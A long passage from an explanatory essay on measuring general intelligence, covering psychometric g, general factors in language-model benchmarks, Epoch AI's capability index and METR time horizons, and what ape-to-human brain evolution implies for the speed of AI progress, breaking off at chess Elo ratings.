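A general factor can appear even when nothing general produces it, as the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916. Suppose the brain has 1,000 small, independent components that each work better in some people than in others, and every test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests then share about 250 of their 500 components, so their scores correlate at about 0.5, which is close to the average correlation between human scores on different tests. An analysis of those scores would find a strong general factor, although no component affects every test.

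In the mutualism model, which Han van der Maas and colleagues published in 2006, abilities start out unrelated and then help one another grow. Reading well helps a child learn more from a maths textbook, and being able to count helps her follow more of what she reads. After some years, children's scores on tests of different abilities correlate.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) therefore separates psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a real capacity that would explain it. Researchers have repeatedly found the first but still argue about the second. The difference matters for engineering because if g is a cause, raising it improves everything at once. In Thomson's model of the brain, improving one component slightly raises scores on half the tests, so a large general gain takes hundreds of separate improvements.

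The psychologist Joel Michell makes the more basic objection that nobody has shown mental attributes to be quantities. Lengths are quantities because they add up, so a 2-metre rod laid end to end with a 3-metre rod matches a 5-metre one. Nobody can combine two people's reasoning ability in this way. In *Quantitative Science and the Definition of Measurement in Psychology* (1997), Michell argued that whether an attribute has this additive structure is an empirical question, and that psychologists had built their scales without asking it. A correlation can't settle the question, because anyone who computes one has already treated the scores as quantities.

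R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey proved in 1964 that additive structure can be tested indirectly, using only rankings. Suppose a person's result depends on the sum of their ability and the test's easiness. If Ann does at least as well in history as Bob does in law, and Bob does at least as well in chemistry as Carol does in history, then Ann must do at least as well in chemistry as Carol does in law. If real results break that rule, no way of assigning numbers will make ability and easiness add up. Michell complains that psychologists seldom checked this before they started measuring.

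### AI models have a general factor too

In March 2024 Ilić and Gignac downloaded the test results of 3,862 language models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and kept 591 models after removing near-duplicates. They compared the models on 12 tests of mathematics, reading, common sense and specialist knowledge. All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, averaging 0.73. A single general factor accounted for 66% of the variance in scores, compared with 40 to 50% in human samples.

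The factor is stronger partly because of the tests used. Some had more than a thousand questions, which no human could answer without tiring, and longer tests give more consistent scores. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63. None of the tests measured spatial ability, and nine of the 12 came from one question bank, MMLU. The final round of pruning also compared the models' names and sizes, so two of the 591 models could still be derived from the same parent model. For these reasons, Ilić and Gignac use the term "artificial general ability" instead of "intelligence".

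The number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) was available for most of the models, and it correlated with the general factor at 0.54. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that.

Model size complicates the comparison with people. In a school with pupils of all ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Size could explain correlations between AI models' test scores in the same way that age explains this one. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that it does, and that a factor analysis that ignores size produces a general factor that mostly reflects size. In his own statistical model, which allows for some measurement error, size influences a few underlying capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. When he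 removed the part of each score that size predicts, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, three quarters of its original value, according to Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*

Developers choose how large to make a model, and larger models do better at both history and algebra. A psychologist looking for a hidden trait would want to control for size, but here the link with size is some evidence that an engineering input can raise intelligence generally. It is not proof, because developers usually give larger models more data as well, and these studies compare existing models instead of changing one thing at a time.

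### Did the general factor weaken?

Krakauer tracked the factor over time, using 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. He computed the first component separately in each period for four older benchmarks (MMLU for general knowledge, GSM8K and MATH for mathematics, and HumanEval for programming).

| Models released | Number of models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
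| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that capabilities rose together while every laboratory was building larger versions of the same kind of model, and that they began to diverge when the laboratories specialised.

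The last row is weak evidence. It covers only four models and four tests, so one odd score can change the result substantially, and no significance test is possible, as Krakauer says. When he pooled all the models with complete scores, the share stayed above 90%. But later models are better at everything, which alone raises the correlations in the pooled data. On a set of five benchmarks, removing the time trend lowered the share from 90% to 77%.

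His better evidence is a fall from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods on those five benchmarks, with seven models in each period. But even this fall could have happened without the models specialising. Once most models get nearly everything right on an old benchmark, the remaining differences are largely noise, which lowers the correlations.

Krakauer also subtracted the general component from the scores. Seven of the ten remaining correlations between tests were negative, which he reads as trade-offs in which, for example, knowledge comes at the expense of code. But the subtraction itself produces most of this negative correlation. All five tests have nearly equal weight in his general component, so what remains of a model's scores must add up to about zero, and a model that is above its own average in one subject has to be below it in another. With five tests, this alone gives an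 average remaining correlation of about −0.25, and his figure is −0.24. The pattern of pairs is more informative. Competition mathematics correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

Zhu had more recent data and set his hypotheses before the analysis. He took a snapshot of a public leaderboard on 6 July 2026 and found 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) with scores on all twelve of his benchmarks. The first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared. Counting each underlying model once raised the figure to about 90%, so the exact percentage is only a rough guide. Newer models tended to score higher on this factor, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in those scores.

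Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid work, and Zhu tested whether they measure something the other eight do not. By the rule he had set in advance, they did not form a separate factor. He then predicted each work benchmark's scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation in the scores, and three factors accounted for 81%. The gain was small but larger than chance would explain. It also depended on using linear formulas. With decision trees, which predicted these benchmarks less well overall, the single average predicted better than the three factors.

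One number therefore summarises most of a leaderboard, and a few more add a little. That is enough to justify an index, provided readers remember that "general" here means general across a set of written tests.

### How Epoch AI builds its index

Factor analysis works best on a full table of scores, but most of the table for AI models is empty. Testers drop a benchmark once models get nearly everything right, and early models would get nearly everything wrong on newer benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the method, used data on 179 models and 38 benchmarks, with only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores.

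Examiners have a similar problem when pupils sit different papers, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) borrows their solution. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- C is the capability of the model, which is its ECI score.
- D is the difficulty of the benchmark, on the same scale.
- α (alpha) is the slope of the benchmark, meaning how sharply its scores respond to capability.

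A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model whose capability rises from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same progress would therefore look more than twice as fast on ARC-AGI as on WeirdML.

The formula allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. Suppose two benchmarks, Easy and Hard, both have a slope of 0.1. An old model scores 50% on Easy, so its capability equals Easy's difficulty. A second model scores 88% on Easy, which puts it 20 points above the old one. The second model also scores 50% on Hard, so Hard is 20 points more difficult than Easy. A new model takes only Hard and scores 88%, so it is 20 points above the second model and 40 above the old one, even though the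 old and new models share no benchmark. This comparison depends entirely on the second model's scores on both benchmarks, which is why Epoch AI leaves out models with too few useful scores.

Nobody knows the slopes beforehand either, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. The calculation does not use release dates or training compute, so when the resulting capability scores rise steadily over time, that rise is a finding rather than an assumption built into the method.

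The original version found the single set of values that best fit the scores. It produced error bars by moving one model's capability until the overall fit became 5% worse, which is a rule of thumb and not a probability. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records the change to a Bayesian model on 4 November 2026. The new method starts with wide ranges for every unknown and generates thousands of sets of values that are consistent with the scores. A model's ECI is its average capability across these sets, and the published interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. To compare two models directly, one can count how often the first has the higher capability.

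The Bayesian version also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others, and it assumes less noise near the top and bottom of the range. If scores on a benchmark typically differ from the predicted values by 10 points around the middle of the range, the method assumes they differ by 6 around 90%. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get a rating, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about its position on the scale.

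### What type of scale the index is

The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving every slope. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, much as Anders Celsius set his by the freezing and boiling points of water. The 2025 paper used a different zero and unit, which put the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. GPT-5's score is 15% higher on the first scale and 46% higher on the second, but these percentages are meaningless because they depend on where the zero is placed.

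Differences seem safer. If a gap of 10 points always means the same thing, the ECI is an interval scale. But that depends on the decision to write the formula with a subtraction. Define a model's "power" as P = 2^(C/10) and a benchmark's "resistance" as R = 2^(D/10). The same formula then becomes

score = P^β / (P^β + R^β)

where β (beta) is the old slope multiplied by a constant, about 14.4. Every model has exactly the same predicted score on every benchmark as before. Three models at 130, 140 and 150 on the ECI improve in equal steps, while on the power scale each is twice the one before. No benchmark result could tell us which version is right, because the two make identical predictions.

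This is close to what Michell warned about. The ECI is an interval scale if we accept the formula, and the good fit supports using it to rank models and predict scores. The fit doesn't show that capability itself comes in equal units, so linear progress on the ECI doesn't show that capability is growing linearly.

### Capability in hours of human work

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, scores them in a familiar unit, time. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take on each one. A model attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

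Suppose a model completes 88% of the tasks that take people 15 minutes, 73% of those that take an hour, 50% of those that take four hours and 27% of those that take 16. Its 50% time horizon is four hours, which is how long a person would need for the task. The model may finish much sooner. For anyone who wants more reliable help, the 80% time horizon is more relevant, and for this model it is only about 35 minutes.

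Time has a true zero, so a two-hour horizon is twice as long as a one-hour horizon. But a model with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as able, and a two-hour task may not be twice as hard as a one-hour task, because some long tasks are only tedious. The horizon also depends on the tasks METR chose, and the same model might have a different horizon on legal or medical tasks.

The method is less reliable for the most capable models. In May 2026, METR warned on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. Finding the 50% point requires tasks on both sides of it, including longer ones that the model usually fails. Such tasks are expensive to produce, because a skilled person has to spend days on each to establish how long it takes. If a model completes most of the longest tasks in the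 set, the 50% point lies beyond them, and the estimate depends on a handful of results and on the assumed shape of the curve.

### The same progress in two units

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* connects the two measures. For the models that had both, it fitted a straight line between the capability score and the logarithm of the time horizon:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

Here C is on the paper's original scale, where GPT-4 has 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The line fit well, with capability scores accounting for 85% of the variation in log horizons. The paper also found that the best available models gained about 0.55 units a year. Starting from GPT-4's score, the formula gives the following.

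| Year | Capability score | Gain in score | Time horizon | Gain in horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | | 4 minutes | |
| 1 | 2.15 | 0.55 | 29 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 2 | 2.70 | 0.55 | 3.6 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 3 | 3.25 | 0.55 | 28 hours | 24 hours |
| 4 | 3.80 | 0.55 | 210 hours | 183 hours |

The score rises by the same amount every year, while the horizon grows by a factor of e^(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, which means it doubles roughly every four months. Two people could therefore agree about every model and still describe progress as steady, based on the third column, or explosive, based on the last. The bottom two rows go well past the horizons of the models behind the formula, so they illustrate the arithmetic and are not forecasts. On the published index, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart, doubling the horizon corresponds very roughly to five points.

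The choice of unit can also make the return on compute look disappointing or impressive for the same models. The paper estimates how capability rises with training compute inside three families of Meta's Llama models, whose members share a training recipe. On average, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units, so capability follows the logarithmic curve of Yudkowsky's "intelligence fizzle". Under the conversion formula, that gain multiplies the time horizon by about 4, so the time horizon follows a power law. The multiple ranges from about 3 to 5.5 across the three families.

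Some findings hold whichever unit is used. The order of the models stays the same, and if the capability score starts to climb faster, as it did in 2024, the doubling time of the horizon also shortens. But whether a steady trend is fast depends on what a unit is worth, which can't be determined from the data alone. Even hours of work need careful interpretation. The paper's simple extrapolation puts the best models at 4.4 units in October 2028, which the formula converts to about 1,900 hours. That is 11 weeks of continuous work, or nearly a year of 40-hour weeks. The paper itself gives 17 weeks, with a range from 2.6 to 30.

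### What one number hides

Two models with the same score can be good at different things. The single-number model in the 2025 paper underestimated some of Anthropic's Claude models on a programming benchmark and overestimated several of them on one that uses images. For Google's Gemini models, it tended to do the reverse. In a separate analysis of much the same data, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found that a second component explained much of the variation in scores that the first did not. He called it "Claudiness", and models that rate high on it are strong at code and weak at vision and mathematics.

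Epoch AI now calculates separate scores for some subjects, and these can reverse the overall ranking. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the overall index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. Astra scores a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable scores 167. A company that chose a model for programming by its overall score would therefore pick Astra, even though Fable does better on the software engineering benchmarks.

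The choice of benchmarks affects the index too. The original method used one average score per benchmark instead of the answers to individual questions, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would have doubled its weight without adding any information. The 2025 paper acknowledges that its benchmarks probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning, and that such tests cover only part of the work people pay for.

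Epoch AI has tested models on tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). Unlike most benchmark questions, these tasks require a model to find the context for itself and to use tools. The graders applied the standards they would apply to a colleague. In October 2026 the leading models, Fable 5.1 and Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average.

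The following month Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two successors and four other models. None met the standard for an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the two highest-ranked models on the ECI. These results are consistent because the index's two fixed points are AI models and it includes no humans, so a model can rank first and still fall short of a competent colleague.

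The test comes from one small research organisation, and a pass-or-fail result is little guide to how far a model is from passing. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand over parts of his own job to AI, and it failed every task. That result isn't directly comparable with the 65% score in October, because Ho counted whole tasks and the later graders gave partial credit. If each task has ten necessary requirements, a model can improve from meeting one to meeting nine and still complete no tasks.

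## From ape brains to human brains

A human brain weighs three to four times as much as a chimpanzee's and has the same main parts, yet humans have walked on the Moon and chimpanzees use only simple tools, such as stones for cracking nuts. People who expect AI to improve abruptly have long cited this comparison because it suggests that a fairly small change to a brain once produced a very large gain in intelligence.

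We can weigh a brain or count its cells, but we have no scale that measures the intelligence of both a chimpanzee and an engineer. Reaching the Moon took a whole civilisation, so the argument depends on how much of that achievement came from better individual brains, and on whether those brains were better because they were bigger.

### Size or design?

On the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the human brain as a "larger and slightly upgraded version of the same hardware" found in other apes. Humans and other apes all have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and humans have no extra module for engineering. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet a huge gap in ability opened between us and other apes. They take this as evidence of at least one threshold effect, but they say nobody knows which change mattered. It may have been communication,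 abstract thought, something nobody has considered, or a mixture.

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky argued that most of the gain from ape to human intelligence came from better algorithms, meaning the way the brain processes information. He reasoned that organ size can change quickly under strong selection. *Australopithecus*, a genus of upright apes that lived in Africa between about four and two million years ago, had a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's. He argued that if quadrupling that brain had been enough to make a human, humans would probably have evolved much sooner.

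That reasoning has a gap, because large brains use a lot of energy and natural selection enlarges them only when the benefits of extra thinking outweigh the energy used. Brains may have grown slowly because bigger ones were not worth the energy until our ancestors had better food, better tools or larger groups. Fossils offer more direct evidence that design matters. *Homo floresiensis*, a metre-tall relative of ours that lived on the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's, but archaeologists have found its bones alongside stone tools that no wild chimpanzee makes.

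If size accounts for most of the leap from ape to human intelligence, developers might get a similar leap by giving an existing AI design more compute. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a model three or four times larger might be enough, or that it might take a new design and a decade of research. They note that OpenAI's GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters and that an unofficial estimate gives GPT-4 about 1.8 trillion, which is roughly five fourfold increases in four years. Whether a fourfold increase produces a leap depends on how close the system already is to a threshold.

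If design explains most of the difference in intelligence between apes and humans, growth in compute is a poor guide to progress in AI, and one good idea could matter more than a new data centre. Yudkowsky drew this conclusion in 2013, calling it "entirely pointless" to use a graph of computing power to predict when AI will arrive, because better algorithms keep changing how much thinking a given computer can do.

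He did reject the idea that steady gains in intelligence always need exponentially growing hardware, because the path from *Australopithecus* to us did not require a hundred times as much brain. But one fourfold increase in brain size can't rule out a logarithmic curve, because each fourfold increase could bring the same large gain. To tell a logarithmic curve from a steeper one, we would need to see a second fourfold increase and measure both gains in the same unit.

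### Would a more efficient brain shrink or grow?

Yudkowsky's most original argument concerns the body's energy budget. The human brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19%. The brain could shrink and leave the spare energy to the immune system, or it could grow and do more thinking. His reasoning goes as follows:

1. In a species near evolutionary balance, one more unit of energy brings about the same reproductive benefit wherever the body spends it. If it did more good in the immune system, individuals with slightly smaller brains and stronger immune systems would leave more offspring until the benefits evened out.
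2. The mutation makes each unit of energy spent on the brain buy more thinking.
3. If extra thinking has little value, the brain shrinks. Someone whose rooms are already bright enough buys efficient light bulbs and pays a smaller bill.
4. If extra thinking is still valuable, the brain grows. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.
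5. The brains of our ancestors grew. Extra thinking must therefore have brought them more offspring, and larger brains must have produced extra thinking.

We can put numbers on this by assuming a formula for how reproductive benefit rises with the amount of thinking, T, and keeping the value of energy elsewhere in the body fixed.

| Benefit of thinking | Brain's energy use after the mutation (before: 20) |
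|---|---|
| Rises with the square root of T | 21.1 |
| Rises with the logarithm of T | 20.0 |
| Approaches a ceiling (−1/T) | 19.5 |

The logarithmic curve is the borderline case, in which the brain uses all of the gain from better algorithms to do more thinking and stays the same size. If better algorithms alone made our ancestors' brains grow, the benefit of thinking must have risen faster than the logarithm of the amount of thinking, which would be evidence against the curve on which the "intelligence fizzle" is based.

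But brains could have grown for other reasons, even without steep returns. On the logarithmic curve, the brain's energy use doubles if energy becomes twice as easy to get or thinking becomes twice as valuable, even when the algorithms stay the same. The anthropologist Richard Wrangham argues that cooking gave our ancestors more energy from the same food. Robin Dunbar, another anthropologist, argues that they needed bigger brains to keep track of larger social groups, which would have made thinking more valuable.

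Even if better algorithms caused the fourfold growth, we can't infer from it how steep the curve was. With the square-root formula, a brain grows fourfold if its algorithms become four times as efficient. If the benefit rises only with T^0.2, the same growth requires a 256-fold improvement in efficiency. Nobody knows how much the algorithms improved, and Yudkowsky says the argument gives very little quantitative information.

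The argument also uses surviving offspring as its measure of benefit, which is a poor measure of intelligence. Yudkowsky points out that John von Neumann had one child. He also infers that selection has not strongly favored bigger brains in recent evolution, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and many people today have larger heads than average without having endangered their mothers at birth. This could be because larger brains no longer added much intelligence, or only because more intelligence no longer led to more offspring.

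### Counting neurons

Weight is a crude measure of how much brain an animal has. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found a better one by counting neurons, as SAPIENS's *How Human Smarts Evolved* recounts. She mashed brain tissue in detergent until only the cell nuclei remained intact, stained those that came from neurons and counted a sample under a microscope. Each neuron has one nucleus, so she could work out the total for the whole brain. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

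| Comparison | Increase in brain weight | Increase in neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse to capybara | 190 times | 22 times |
| Marmoset to macaque | 11 times | 10 times |
| Marmoset to human | 190 times | 134 times |

For the same increase in brain weight, primates gained about six times as many neurons as rodents. As rodent brains get larger, their neurons also get larger, and the connections between them grow longer and thicker. A rodent with 86 billion neurons would need a brain weighing 35 kilograms. Jon Kaas, who collaborates with Herculano-Houzel, thinks primates avoided this enlargement by keeping most connections local and using perhaps 1% of their neurons for long-distance communication.

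The human brain has about as many neurons as we would expect in a primate brain of its size. If neurons increase roughly in step with weight, a chimpanzee should have between 20 and 30 billion. The human brain therefore fits the description of a larger version of the same hardware, but it also shows how much the gain from size can depend on design. Primates acquired their way of building brains more than 60 million years ago, and without it a brain of human weight would have held far fewer neurons. The anthropologist Robert Barton accepts that primates pack their neurons more densely than other mammals, but he wants more data before he believes that they also add neurons faster as brain size increases, because Herculano-Houzel had studied only about a dozen of several hundred primate species.

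More neurons seem to bring more ability, at least on simple tests. In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues compared 36 species on self-control, for example whether an animal reaches around a transparent barrier to get food instead of bumping into it. Absolute brain size predicted performance best, while brain size relative to the body, which scientists had long used as a rough guide to intelligence, predicted it poorly. Herculano-Houzel later found that the number of neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, predicted performance about as well as absolute brain size and also explained the good results of some birds. The Eurasian jay's brain is smaller than a walnut but has nearly 530 million neurons in the region equivalent to the cortex.

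Self-control is only one ability, and the pattern has exceptions. Long-finned pilot whales have not built anything, yet in 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the species has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, roughly twice the human figure. They used a different counting method, so the comparison is imprecise.

### More capacity, new abilities

In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) propose that humans became different through a general increase in how much information the brain can store, and pass between its systems, in a given time. Many psychologists have instead looked for one special adaptation, such as grammar or the ability to guess what others are thinking. Cantlon and Piantadosi call these "silver bullet" theories and reject them. A special instinct for grammar would not explain why people are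 also better at mathematics, toolmaking and remembering lists.

Their theory predicts that other primates will show partial success at supposedly human abilities and fail when a task involves too much information. In one puzzle-box study they cite, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys could learn a one-stage or two-stage solution by watching, but only children aged three and four could copy the three-stage one. The theory also has a plausible biological mechanism. The number of neurons in the cortex depends on how many precursor cells an embryo has and how long they keep producing neurons, which is longer in humans than in other primates. A few genetic changes could extend this period.

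If they are right, growing capacity can have threshold effects. An animal that can keep track of only two steps at a time cannot learn a rule linking three, however long it practises. One that can keep track of three can learn every rule of that size, in any subject. This is the most direct biological support for the view that much of the gain in intelligence from apes to humans came from brain size. But it is a theory that ties together existing results, and some comparisons of memory are hard to interpret. Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, says that chimpanzees have better working memory than people. In the best-known experiment, from 2007, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu beat university students at recalling the positions of numbers that flashed on a screen, though people who practised the task later matched him.

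Differences among humans provide weaker evidence. Yudkowsky gave the correlation between brain size and IQ as about 0.3. A much larger analysis, published in 2022 by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues, combined studies of more than 26,000 people and put most reasonable estimates in the mid-0.20s. At a correlation of 0.25, brain size accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores, and people with brains 10% larger than average would score about four points higher on average. Part of that difference may come from something that affects both brain size and IQ, such as childhood nutrition.

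Yudkowsky adds that a 25% larger brain can't be enough for superintelligence, because some people already have brains that large. But a weak correlation between brain size and intelligence among people doesn't rule out a large effect of size between species. Human brains differ far less from one another than from chimpanzee brains, and Cantlon and Piantadosi make no claim about differences within a species.

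### How much of the gap is culture?

In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved to death beside Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate the same fern as the Yandruwandha, nardoo, but probably without the full preparation that makes it safe. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, uses cases like this to argue that human brains achieve little without knowledge passed down from others. *What Makes Us Smart* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) rejects the "myth of the heroic brain", the assumption that the power of individual brains explains human success. Henrich describes societies as "collective brains" that accumulate knowledge faster when they are larger and better connected.

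A 2007 experiment supports them. Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half and 106 chimpanzees. On physical problems, which covered space, quantity and causes, both groups got about 68% right. On social problems, such as learning a solution by watching someone, the children got about 74% right and the chimpanzees about half as many. The children had years of brain development ahead of them, so the test may understate the gap on physical problems. The social gap may be overstated because the chimpanzees had to learn from humans rather than other chimpanzees.

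Vinding concludes that the gap between chimpanzees and modern humans came from gaining abilities that had been entirely absent, which can happen only once. Humans went from having no symbolic language to having one, and from having no accumulating technology to having a great deal. Most of what separates us from chimpanzees today also appeared long after the human brain did, as people built on one another's inventions over thousands of years. He argues that a smarter AI could improve on our physics but could not repeat the step from having no physics to having some.

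Culture can also produce a threshold effect. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, AI researcher Richard Ngo cites work on copying by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts for about 10 learners on average. At 95% it lasts for about 20, and at 99% for about 100. (The same calculation applies to the theorem-proving program that builds on its own results.) A small improvement in each member's memory or attention could therefore greatly increase how much knowledge a group keeps.

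Yudkowsky anticipated the cultural objection in 2013. He thought that chimpanzees would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, so culture needs a certain kind of brain. He also doubted that humans have already gained most of the benefits of sharing knowledge, because people pass on skills slowly and imperfectly, while an AI could copy everything it has learned into thousands of other AIs. He conceded that going from no sharing to a little may matter more than going from a little to perfect sharing, and that growth records alone can hardly settle the question.

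The brain still has a role in the cultural account. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) reports Henrich's view that genes and culture have shaped each other for more than a million years, and that natural selection specifically favoured the capacity for culture. If better brains made more culture possible, which in turn made better brains more useful, then neither explains a fixed share of the gap. But the cultural account weakens the comparison with AI, because a brain three or four times larger was not enough on its own to get humans to the Moon.

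Quintin Pope goes further in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation. Natural selection makes one update per generation, and before culture, nearly everything an animal had learned died with it. Pope calculates that even if culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of that learning, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do. This figure treats a change in one brain and a generation of natural selection as comparable units, which nobody has shown they are. His main point doesn't depend on the figure. Our ancestors were losing a vast amount of learning, and the gain from starting to preserve it could happen only once.

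Pope argues that AI developers have no waste on that scale to eliminate and already train their models on human writing. He concludes that human evolution is no evidence at all for a sudden jump in AI, though he accepts that one could happen in other ways, such as AI systems taking over AI research. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that by his standard almost no historical comparison would count, since we can nearly always find a mechanism that differs in the new case. That is a fair objection to "no evidence at all", but a specific explanation for the human jump does make it weaker evidence about intelligence in general. Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this, saying that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI because AI systems had some knowledge of both from the beginning.

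### Evolution was not trying to build engineers

A different objection, from Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), is that natural selection was not favoring chimpanzees that were better at technology, science or accumulating knowledge, so a few simple changes might have made them much better at all three. These abilities could then improve quickly once circumstances began to favor them. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage, so he expects AI's usefulness to rise more steadily.

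Graphics processors are an example of the pattern he has in mind. For years chip companies improved them steadily for video games, and hardly anyone cared how well they trained neural networks. When researchers tried them for that purpose, the computing power available for AI jumped, even though the chips themselves had improved gradually.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about the implications. Yudkowsky replied that natural selection added relatively few genes, yet humans gained a wide range of new abilities at once. He concluded that there must be places in the space of possible minds where "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side". In his view, evolution took so long to reach such a place because it wasn't selecting for engineering ability, but the place still exists and AI developers may reach it too. He accused Christiano of assuming that progress is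 smooth by default and then dismissing the main counterexample because its circumstances were different.

Both arguments can be right, because Yudkowsky's is about which designs are possible and Christiano's is about when people will find them. Human evolution is good evidence that a modest change can bring broad new abilities. How abruptly AI gains such abilities depends on whether developers find the useful changes early, when each makes only a small difference, or overlook them until systems are large enough for one change to make an enormous difference.

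Ngo doubts that developers will find every simple improvement to AI early. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* he gives a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at culture, and only a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI. His example of an oversight is neural networks, which most AI researchers dismissed for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version in 1969. If compute multiplies the value of a good idea, an idea found late, when researchers have much more compute, produces a bigger jump.

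### One lineage, and its own descendants are the judges

The evidence comes from a single species, our own. Even if intelligent life almost never evolves, anyone who asks about it lives on a planet where it did. Yudkowsky explains this selection effect with an example about lockpickers, drawing on work by Hanson and by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. Many lockpickers each have five hours to open five locks. Some of the locks take ten hours on average and others take a hundred. The few people who open all five in time will have spent about as long on the ten-hour locks as on the hundred-hour ones, because anyone who was slower on any of them failed. The winners therefore can't tell from their own times which locks were hardest.

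The same reasoning suggests that very improbable steps in our history should be spread fairly evenly over it. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, so five such steps would typically be hundreds of millions of years apart. The path from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* took about four million years, less than a thousandth of that time. Yudkowsky concludes that the improbable steps, if there were any, probably came much earlier, perhaps with the first life or the first complex cells. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that the last stretch took extraordinary luck.

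Yudkowsky argues that if each improvement in intelligence had been much harder to evolve than the one before, other species should have nearly caught up with humans, and chimpanzees might have a simple language by now. He notes that many species are poisonous, but none has taken over the world with poisons far better than everyone else's. But chimpanzees may have stayed behind because their way of life never rewarded language, whatever the returns on intelligence were. We can't tell these explanations apart because we have only one lineage that reached human intelligence.

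The timing of human evolution is also a poor guide to the speed of AI. By the standard formula, a gene that gives a 3% advantage takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of half a million, which for humans is roughly 20,000 years. Our ancestors' brains tripled in size over about three million years, which is less than a thousandth of a per cent per generation. Engineers can copy an improvement into every machine they own the same day and quadruple the size of a system between one version and the next. If AI had the same returns curve as the brain, it could move along that curve in years instead of millions of years, but we can't determine from skulls and neuron counts whether the two curves are the same.

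## Chess and Go programs: skill bought with computing power

Skill at chess and Go is the strongest candidate for a mental skill that has become an engineering quantity. Board games have a common unit of ability, which we lack for comparing the brains of different species. A programmer can also double a chess program's computing power, leave everything else alone, and run thousands of games to see what changed.

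### What a rating means

Elo ratings, which are named after the physicist Arpad Elo, rest on this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

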